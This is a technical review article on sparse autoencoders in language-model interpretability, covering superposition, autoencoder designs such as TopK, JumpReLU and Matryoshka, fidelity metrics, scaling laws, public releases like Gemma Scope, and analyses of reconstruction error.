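# Lessons from the First Year and a Half of Sparse Autoencoder Research on Large Language Models

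## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it was meant to find

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. For a large language model, it takes the list of numbers at one point in the model's computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item stands for one meaningful concept, such as Arabic script or legal terminology, so that a person could see what the model is representing at that moment. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain neural networks by breaking their computation into parts people can understand.

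Sparse autoencoders dominated this field from autumn 2023 to spring 2025. Near the end of that period, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called them "the hot topic" of "the last year and a half" in a post titled *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. The post was about a paper in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods.

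### Neurons, features and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its own output to it, so in late layers the stream contains contributions from all the earlier ones. Most layers contain a feed-forward block, or MLP, whose hidden units are the model's neurons.

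Working out what each neuron in a model responds to is a difficult way to understand the model, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could scramble the coordinates of a residual stream vector and undo the scrambling in the weights that read from it without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something.

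Researchers instead look for directions in the space of activations. A feature here is a property that the model represents, and the working assumption is that each feature has its own direction. Under this assumption, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, an introductory post, gives the example of a model that outputs "prince" because its activation is 2 times a "royal" direction plus 0.5 times a "male" direction plus 3 times a "young" direction.

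A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. High-dimensional spaces have room for many features with only slight overlap, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, so measuring along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. Interference stays low if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens.

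Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case of superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where two features share a single number. One feature adds 1 to the number, the other subtracts 1, and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. A decoder that reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel out. It recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% for features present on 1% of inputs. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. Superposition thus depends on sparse features and on a nonlinear step that filters out the interference.

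Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained a toy network to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most later work on superposition has also used idealised features that are sparse and uncorrelated. The concepts in ordinary text, however, tend to occur together.

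Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. Suppose that a layer with two neurons stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues described another way that polysemantic neurons could arise. They imagined a model with one neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training would favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in real language models. Neurons may also be a better starting point than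 the field had assumed, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the output of sparse autoencoders.

### How the autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, interpreting a layer means recovering a large set of overlapping directions from its activations alone. Standard tools such as principal component analysis cannot do this because they return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. The task is feasible only because few features are present at a time. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder is an approximate way of solving it that takes relatively little compute.

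The network has two halves. For an activation x, the encoder computes a list of strengths c:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of c belongs to one latent, which is the name for a unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer. The decoder then builds a reconstruction x̂ from the strengths:

x̂ = Dc + a

Each column of D is the direction that one latent contributes, and a is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms:

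loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … )

The squared error favors accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the latents' strengths, favors using few latents at once. Designers usually fix the columns of D at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the strengths smaller and the columns longer. Training uses no labels, so the dictionary can contain concepts that no researcher thought to look for.

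The width of an autoencoder is its number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the activations of a 512-neuron layer over 8 billion tokens. L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of latents active on one token. The loss uses the L1 sum instead of L0 because a count changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. A latent is dead if it never fires. Ordinary training cannot revive a dead latent because ReLU passes no gradient through a unit whose output is zero, so an autoencoder with many dead latents has a smaller dictionary than its width suggests. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

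The encoder is deliberately simple, with one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, which is roughly what an MLP layer can do. More powerful algorithms for dictionary learning exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might extract features that the language model itself could not access. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, simplified the design further by using the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, so the same direction is used to detect a concept and to add it to the reconstruction.

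For example, suppose that a model has three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Only the first feature is present, at strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). The autoencoder has three latents and uses the three directions as both its encoder weights and its decoder columns. Each latent has a bias of −0.5, and there is no offset.

- Multiplying the activation by the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1.
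- Adding the bias gives 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, and ReLU turns these into the latents (1.5, 0, 0).
- The decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0), so the reconstruction is (1.5, 0).
- One latent is active, so L0 on this token is 1. The squared error is 0.5², or 0.25.

The autoencoder has identified the right feature but underestimated its strength. The L1 penalty favours this underestimate, so it isn't just a result of the chosen bias. With λ = 1, the loss here is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, whereas a perfect reconstruction at strength 2 would have a loss of 0 + 2 = 2. Many later designs try to separate determining whether a latent fires from estimating how strongly it fires.

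The same autoencoder fails when features are present together. If the features along (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The three products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, the bias brings them to 0, 0 and −1.5, and no latent fires. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder of any kind could distinguish that activation from one with no features present.

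In this example, the latents match the features by assumption. In a trained language model, nobody knows the feature directions beforehand, and a latent may match a feature, a fragment of one, a blend of several, or nothing that the model uses. The early papers used "feature" for both the autoencoder's units and the model's features. Shi and colleagues reserve "latent" for the autoencoder's units, because the method still has to show that they match the model's features. "Feature" also lacks an agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, though they admitted it was slightly circular.

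### From the first papers to the critical results

The method reached language models through a 2022 interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated synthetic activations from directions they had chosen and found, to their slight surprise, that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered those directions. Their results on a small language model were much less clear. Others repeated the synthetic experiment, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, according to the replication post *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Two larger studies followed in the autumn of 2023.

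- September 2023: Cunningham and colleagues train autoencoders on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.
- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues decompose the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer.
- May 2024: Anthropic extends the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.
- June 2024: Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI publish *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with a design that keeps only the strongest latents on each token.
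- August 2024: Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope, an open collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models.
- January 2025: *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports similarly interpretable latents in trained and untrained models. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents.
- February 2025: Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, dispute that the latents are basic units. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, find no consistent advantage over simpler classifiers.
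- March 2025: SAEBench gives the field a shared set of tests.

### Three claims about the latents

Much of the later disagreement goes back to three claims that the early papers tended not to distinguish: that people can understand the latents, that the latents together account for the activation, and, most ambitiously, that the latents are the units the model uses.

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth network features", and they wanted a dictionary with a close match for every one. Their main evidence was that the latents scored higher on interpretability than neurons and other decompositions, and that editing a few latents changed the model's behaviour on one task more precisely than the alternatives did. They concluded that "it is possible to resolve superposition in language models". Bricken and colleagues were more guarded,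 taking what they called an agnostic position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They nevertheless conjectured an idealised set of "true features" that an unlimited dictionary would return.

A latent could make sense to a reader and still play no part in the model's output, because training an autoencoder uses only the activations, not what the model later does with them. Such a latent might track a pattern in the text that is present in the activations but that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues recognized this risk and separately checked that removing or amplifying selected latents changed the model's predictions in the expected way.

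Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that latents match features either. In the plane with three features, a dictionary of four latents that point right, left, up and down can reproduce every activation exactly with at most two active, but only the latent pointing right matches a feature.

Latents can even be understandable and reconstruct well without being the model's own units. Leask and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A small autoencoder might learn those six. A larger one might learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because this lowers the L1 penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, for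 a penalty of about 1.41. Each of the nine latents has an obvious meaning and the reconstruction is perfect, but the network has no "blue square" feature.

Each claim therefore needs its own test. To test whether people understand a latent, researchers write a description of it and check how well the description predicts where the latent fires on new text. To test whether the latents account for the activation, they replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure the error and how much the model's next-token predictions worsen. Neither test shows whether the latents are the model's own units. According to Leask and colleagues, that would require a set of units that is unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. Evidence on these points has to come from other sources, such as artificial data with known features, comparisons between separate training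 runs, or interventions on the model. Shi and colleagues divide the claims further, into six levels. The lowest is that an activation carries some statistical trace of a feature, and the highest is that an account in terms of features correctly predicts the effect of interventions that were not used to fit it.

For a real language model, all such evidence is indirect. Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that no ground truth exists for the concepts a language model uses, and that most studies had relied on proxies such as reconstruction error, which are easy to optimise but may not track understanding. They argued that a method that truly exposes a model's concepts should also improve results on a practical task that is hard to fake.

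## How faithfully the autoencoders reproduce a model's activity

Researchers use explained variance and loss recovered to test whether an autoencoder's latents together account for an activation. Neither means much without the L0 and the width, because an autoencoder can gain accuracy by using more latents per token or by choosing them from a larger dictionary.

### Two measures of fidelity

Explained variance compares the autoencoder's squared error with the error of a trivial guess, the average activation x̄:

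explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for an autoencoder that always returns the average activity, and negative for one that does worse. Many papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this score.

The second measure uses the model's loss, which is the average penalty for its next-token predictions, so lower is better. Researchers run the model three times on the same text: unaltered, with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and with the activation deleted, meaning set to zero. Then

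loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_reconstructed) / (L_deleted − L_unaltered)

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0. Deleting the residual stream at one layer raises it to 12.0, and replacing the stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 3.2. Loss recovered is then 8.8/9.0, or 97.8%, even though a rise of 0.2 can equal the gap between the model and a much weaker one. The score is high mainly because deleting the residual stream leaves the later layers with almost no information.

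The same rise in loss can also give a very different score elsewhere in the model. If the reconstruction replaces the output of a single MLP layer, and deleting that output raises the loss only from 3.0 to 4.0, then a rise of 0.2 gives a loss recovered of 80%.

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI first released in June 2024, objects that even a poor reconstruction of the residual stream can score well on this scale. It proposes measuring how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model running on reconstructions. The paper's largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents and reads GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, recovers 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4 running on its reconstructions has the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining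 compute.

The compute scale has its own bias, because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss becomes a large factor of compute. A model running on reconstructions may also make different mistakes from a weaker model with the same loss. Only a developer with a family of similar models, trained with known amounts of compute, can calculate the equivalent compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler primary measure, the rise in loss itself, which it calls delta loss. This avoids the deletion baseline, but the reader still has to know how much a given rise matters for the model in question.

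### The first results

The 2023 autoencoders lost a good deal of the information in a model's activity. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose from about 3.2 to 3.7. They concluded that their dictionaries failed to capture all the information in the layer.

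Cunningham and colleagues also varied the sparsity penalty and plotted unexplained variance against L0. The curves were smooth. If activations were sums of a definite number of features, one might expect a bend where extra latents stopped helping much. They took the smoothness as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one, though they said confirming this would need many more experiments.

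Bricken and colleagues reported that, for the 512-neuron MLP layer of their one-layer transformer, a dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss and one of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advised taking these numbers "with a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further improvement in loss would require more latents than the last. Their 79% is not comparable with the 98.2% for GPT-4, and the difference between them doesn't measure progress between 2023 and 2024, because deleting the only MLP layer of a small model is a much milder baseline than deleting the residual stream of a large one.

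### Shrinkage, and how the designs changed

Both of these studies used an L1 penalty, which causes an error that longer training cannot remove. Take one latent whose direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to those of all the other active latents. If the feature is present at strength a and the latent's value is z, the latent contributes

(a − z)² + λz

to the loss. The slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which equals zero when

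z = a − λ/2

If a is below λ/2, the best value is z = 0. With λ = 1 and a = 2, the best value is 1.5, which is what the three-latent autoencoder in the earlier example produced. Above λ/2, the penalty subtracts the same amount at every strength, so with λ = 1 a feature at strength 10 loses 5% of its value and a feature at strength 1 loses half. Researchers call this shrinkage. A smaller λ reduces it but also lets more weak latents fire, which raises L0.

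Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, and searched for the latent strengths that gave the most accurate reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's. In their own design, which has no such penalty, the corrections were smaller and went up about as often as down. Correcting the strengths improved both kinds of autoencoder but closed only part of the gap between them, so the ReLU autoencoders must also have had a worse dictionary or a worse selection of active latents.

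Five designs followed between April 2024 and 2025. The first four use different methods to separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how strongly they are active.

From each activation, **gated** autoencoders separately compute whether a latent fires and how strongly. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first computation, so it no longer reduces the strengths.

**TopK** autoencoders, designed by Gao and colleagues, have no sparsity penalty. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only the squared error. Researchers can choose L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. With 32,768 latents and the same L0, TopK had a lower error than ReLU and about the same error as Gated. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over ReLU grew with width. TopK's advantage was larger when measured by the model's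 loss than by squared error. At equal L0 and equal squared error, its reconstructions of GPT-2 small's activations added less loss than those of the other designs.

**JumpReLU** autoencoders give each latent its own threshold θ. A value above θ passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 turns inputs of 2.0 and 0.4 into 1.5 and 0, whereas a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 turns them into 2.0 and 0. The training loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

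loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

Because a count has no useful gradient, training uses an approximate gradient that depends only on values close to the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues found that a wide window around the threshold gave good sparsity but worse fidelity, and that with a narrow one the thresholds failed to train at all. They describe JumpReLU as having a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity than the other designs. Unlike TopK, it can use more latents on some tokens than on others.

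**BatchTopK** brings the same flexibility to TopK by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens. Suppose k is 1 and the latents have perpendicular directions. Their values are 2.0, 0.9 and 0.4 on one token and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on another. TopK keeps the largest value on each token, 2.0 and 0.6, and the squares of the discarded values add up to 1.02. BatchTopK keeps the two largest values overall, 2.0 and 0.9, and the squares of the discarded values add up to 0.57. L0 averages 1 per token in both cases, but BatchTopK leaves the second token with no active latents.

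**Matryoshka** autoencoders, named after the Russian dolls, order the latents into nested groups, such as the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and the full 32,000. Each group must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it, and training minimizes the sum of the groups' errors. The design aims to keep broad concepts whole in the early latents as the dictionary grows, rather than to improve fidelity. The smaller groups' errors pull training away from the best reconstruction by the full dictionary, so fidelity is probably somewhat lower at equal L0.

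The designs can also be combined. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained its autoencoders with TopK, then replaced the fixed limit of k active latents with a threshold set so that k would be active on average. An L1 penalty can have little effect on reconstruction if something else enforces sparsity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) added one to a GPT-2 TopK autoencoder with 3,072 latents and k = 64, and both L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

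More recent changes to the encoder have barely affected fidelity. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard BatchTopK autoencoder with two variants that score latents by the angle between the activation and the latent's direction. All three had 65,536 latents and took their input from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. Their explained variance differed by at most 0.4%, and all three scored between 0.991 and 0.993 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well the model's loss is preserved. However, the variants were about 14 percentage points more accurate at classifying concepts from a single latent.

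### What width and compute buy

Better designs leave open how much error a larger dictionary would remove. Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws to autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations, which they had first centred and scaled to length 1. For the best autoencoder at each compute budget, the unexplained variance followed

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute used for training the autoencoder, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The small exponent makes progress expensive. Ten times the compute reduces the second term by about 18%, and halving that term takes roughly 4,000 times the compute. The first term, 0.09, does not fall at all.

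Part of the improvement comes from the larger dictionary offering more latents to choose from. Identifying one latent among 16,384 takes 14 bits, and one among 16 million takes about 24, so a wider autoencoder can carry more detail at the same L0. Gao and colleagues therefore thought comparing errors across widths was not quite fair. The usefulness of the latents matters more than the reconstruction, which is only a means of training them.

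Gao and colleagues also fitted a law for width and k together, using autoencoders trained until they stopped improving. In this law, the error that remains however wide the dictionary is about 0.27 · k^(−0.085). This is 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128, well above the 9% in the compute law, so the estimated floor depends heavily on the form of the fit. These floors cannot be true limits, because with enough latents an autoencoder could devote one to every direction that ever occurs and reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent, while explaining nothing. Within the range they trained, though, some of the error barely changed with width. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or unstructured noise, as discussed in the next section.

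Larger dictionaries also need more data. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. Doubling the width therefore required about one and a half times as many tokens, and about three times the compute if the compute per token also doubles. With k fixed at 32, larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

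An autoencoder can also have more latents than it uses. In May 2024 Anthropic trained ReLU autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, but Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the largest one's latents were alive. In their own experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-latent autoencoder by starting each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder column and adding a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave.

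### The open releases

Because training at this scale takes a lot of compute, most researchers use autoencoders that others have published. Gemma Scope (August 2024) provides JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for a few layers of the 27B model, with widths from 16,384 to about 1 million. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 2,000 autoencoders, counting the different sparsity levels, with over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Llama Scope followed in October 2024 with 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, at widths of 32,768 and 131,072. Google released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models in 2025. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with widths from 32K to 128K and k set to 50 or 100.

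Each collection's developers evaluated it on different text and excluded different tokens, so the published figures are not directly comparable. Delisle and Tan re-evaluated many of the released autoencoders on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The table gives their results for the residual stream at one layer of each model, converted from unexplained to explained variance. The last column excludes the direction along which the model's activations vary most.

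| Release and model | Layer | Width | L0 | Explained variance | Same, without the largest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 small | 8 | 32K | 32 | 82% | 82% |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 small | 8 | 128K | 32 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 16K | 42 | 76% | 70% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 64K | 38 | 79% | 74% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 64K | 74 | 82% | 78% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 16K | 127 | 82% | 72% |
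| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 128K | 110 | 85% | 77% |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 32K | 32 | 63% | 62% |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 128K | 35 | 68% | 68% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 16K | 61 | 88% | 73% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 64K | 60 | 89% | 75% |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B | 18 | 64K | 50 | 67% | 66% |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B | 18 | 64K | 100 | 72% | 72% |

The safest comparisons are between autoencoders for the same model and layer. In Gemma 2 2B, quadrupling the width at an L0 of about 40 adds roughly 3 percentage points, and so does nearly doubling L0 at a fixed width. Llama Scope gains 5 points from quadrupling its width. Comparisons between models are much less reliable. Llama Scope's 68% is below the 79% of a Gemma Scope autoencoder with half the width and a similar L0, but Llama-3.1-8B is a larger model, and its activations may be harder to reconstruct.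 The GPT-2 figures measure a different quantity, because OpenAI first centred and rescaled the activations for each token.

The last column matters because explained variance can flatter too. Many language models produce what researchers call massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, very often the first token of a text. These outliers can put most of the variance along one direction, known as the first principal component. An autoencoder that reproduces that direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how it handles the rest. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

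unexplained variance elsewhere ≈ (total unexplained variance) / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with 14,336 latents and k = 64 on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where the largest direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance (w). These explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Excluding the largest direction also reverses one ranking among the public releases. At a width of 64K, Gemma Scope 2 explains 89% of the total variance, and the Gemma Scope autoencoder with an L0 of 74 explains 82%. Outside the largest direction, the figures are 75% and 78%. The models and the L0 differ, so these figures don't show whether the newer autoencoders are better or worse.

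An autoencoder's score can change with the length of the test passages. Delisle and Tan tested a published autoencoder for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and k = 32. It explained 98% of the variance on 128-token passages and 88% on 2,049-token ones. Short passages contain proportionally more first tokens, and so more outliers. With the largest direction excluded, the score barely changed, from 81% to 82%.

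Some developers remove the outliers before training, but the resulting autoencoders reconstruct those outliers poorly. The Qwen Team filtered out activations with extremely large norms, and the Qwen-Scope rows in the table leave out a similar set, about 0.8% of tokens. When Delisle and Tan put those tokens back, the layer 7 autoencoder with k = 50 went from explaining 76% of the variance to doing slightly worse than predicting the average activation every time. They also trained a GPT-2 autoencoder on filtered data. When they substituted its reconstructions on every token, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an autoencoder trained on all tokens. Anyone who substitutes reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on filtered data should therefore leave the activations of extreme tokens unchanged.

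Delisle and Tan's own remedy is to subtract the largest direction before the autoencoder processes the activation, then add it back. In three of the models they examined, a standard TopK autoencoder used about 63 of its 64 active latents for that direction whenever a massive activation occurred. Handling it separately frees those latents for other content. The change reduced the error outside the largest direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested.

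Explained variance can also hide differences between parts of a model. In Gemma Scope, autoencoders for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs left similar fractions of variance unexplained, but those for the residual stream increased the model's loss more. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because one layer's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in it changes the input to later layers only slightly, while the same relative error in the stream itself affects everything downstream.

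In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues reported a different ordering. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, using widths of 16K and 65K and an L0 of 80 or 160 for the 1.7B model. Of these, the attention autoencoders preserved the model's performance worst. The two results may be compatible, because the Qwen3 study describes its score as how much performance is recovered. If that is measured relative to deletion, attention autoencoders are at a disadvantage, since deleting an attention output harms the model little and so leaves little to recover. In the same study, doubling L0 had only a small effect on explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions. The residual-stream autoencoders performed well in the first two layers, much worse in the next few, and gradually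 better after that.

Loss recovered is now so high that it barely separates one autoencoder from another. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score of 98.9% for a BatchTopK autoencoder on Qwen3-8B with 64K latents and an L0 of 87. An autoencoder of the same design and width, trained on a random 1% of the data, scored 98.4% at an L0 of 86. Using a hundred times as much data raised the score by only half a percentage point, although it reduced the unrecovered loss by nearly a third, from 1.6% to 1.1%.

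## What the reconstruction leaves out

The open autoencoders compared above leave between 11% and 37% of the variance in their models' activations unexplained. A description in terms of latents could still be nearly complete if the models don't use this remainder. But if the remainder contains features, the description omits them, and nobody could find them by studying the latents.

### Comparing the error with random noise

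In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether an autoencoder's error does as much damage as a random error of the same size. For each activation x with reconstruction x̂, he picked a random point at the same distance from x, then ran the model once with x̂ in place of x and once with the random point. He measured the damage with KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the change, and is 0 if they are identical. Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so it can miss changes in the other probabilities.

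Gurnee tested autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens. At every layer, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than the random point did, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. Shrinkage was not the cause, because rescaling x to the length of x̂ hardly affected the predictions. A build-up of errors across tokens was not the cause either, since the ratio stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token.

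Gurnee offered several explanations. The L1 penalty might suppress dense features, which are present on most tokens. For example, GPT-2's encoding of a token's position takes up about 20 dimensions, so position alone could require 20 active latents. Some features might not be linear, or the autoencoders might need more training. The random errors might also be too mild a comparison. If activations vary in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the rest don't affect the model's output, half of a random error's squared length has no effect.

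Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this last explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They reproduced Gurnee's gap between reconstruction errors and random errors of the same length, then replaced the random direction with the difference between two activations from other texts. If activations are sums of feature directions, this difference is too, and it stays in the part of the space that the model uses. Errors of the same length in these directions did about as much damage as the reconstruction errors, though the match varied by layer.

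The autoencoder's error therefore disturbs the model about as much as an equally large mixture of real features would. This alone doesn't prove that the error contains features, because artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations had almost the same effect.

Another experiment suggests that a sum of latents lacks something that real activations have. Small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's output, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations, built from latents in statistically realistic combinations, that had no such plateaus. The difference could come from content that the autoencoder leaves out, or from a pattern in how latents combine that the artificial activations didn't reproduce.

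### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself. They asked how much of it a linear map could predict from the activation:

x − x̂ = Bx + r

Here B is a matrix fitted by regression, Bx is the linear error, and r is the nonlinear error that remains. The split is informative because a missing feature leaves a linear error, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the features' directions are perpendicular and the dictionary lacks the feature along d. The strength of that feature is d·x, so the error is (d·x)d, which is linear in x. A latent that fires when it shouldn't, or fails to fire because the feature is just below its threshold, causes an error that no linear map can fully predict.

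Engels and colleagues applied this to 329 autoencoders from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. Its predictions did not simply point along the activation, so it did more than undo shrinkage. A separate regression predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, so one can largely predict from an activation how badly the autoencoder will reconstruct it. Large autoencoders also mostly had high error on the same tokens as small ones.

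The linear part shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across widths at a fixed L0, though at some other layers it fell a little with width. For example, one autoencoder might leave 24% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear, and a wider one might leave 18%, a third of it linear. The nonlinear error is 12% of the variance in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from the linear part. This pattern suggests that the features a wider dictionary adds were previously part of the linear error.

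If these trends continue, wider dictionaries alone will not remove either the linear or the nonlinear error. The fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even in very large dictionaries. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel that carries some directions straight to the output. Delisle and Tan do this for the largest direction. With 64 active latents, their standard autoencoders still missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside that direction, though 64 principal components missed more.

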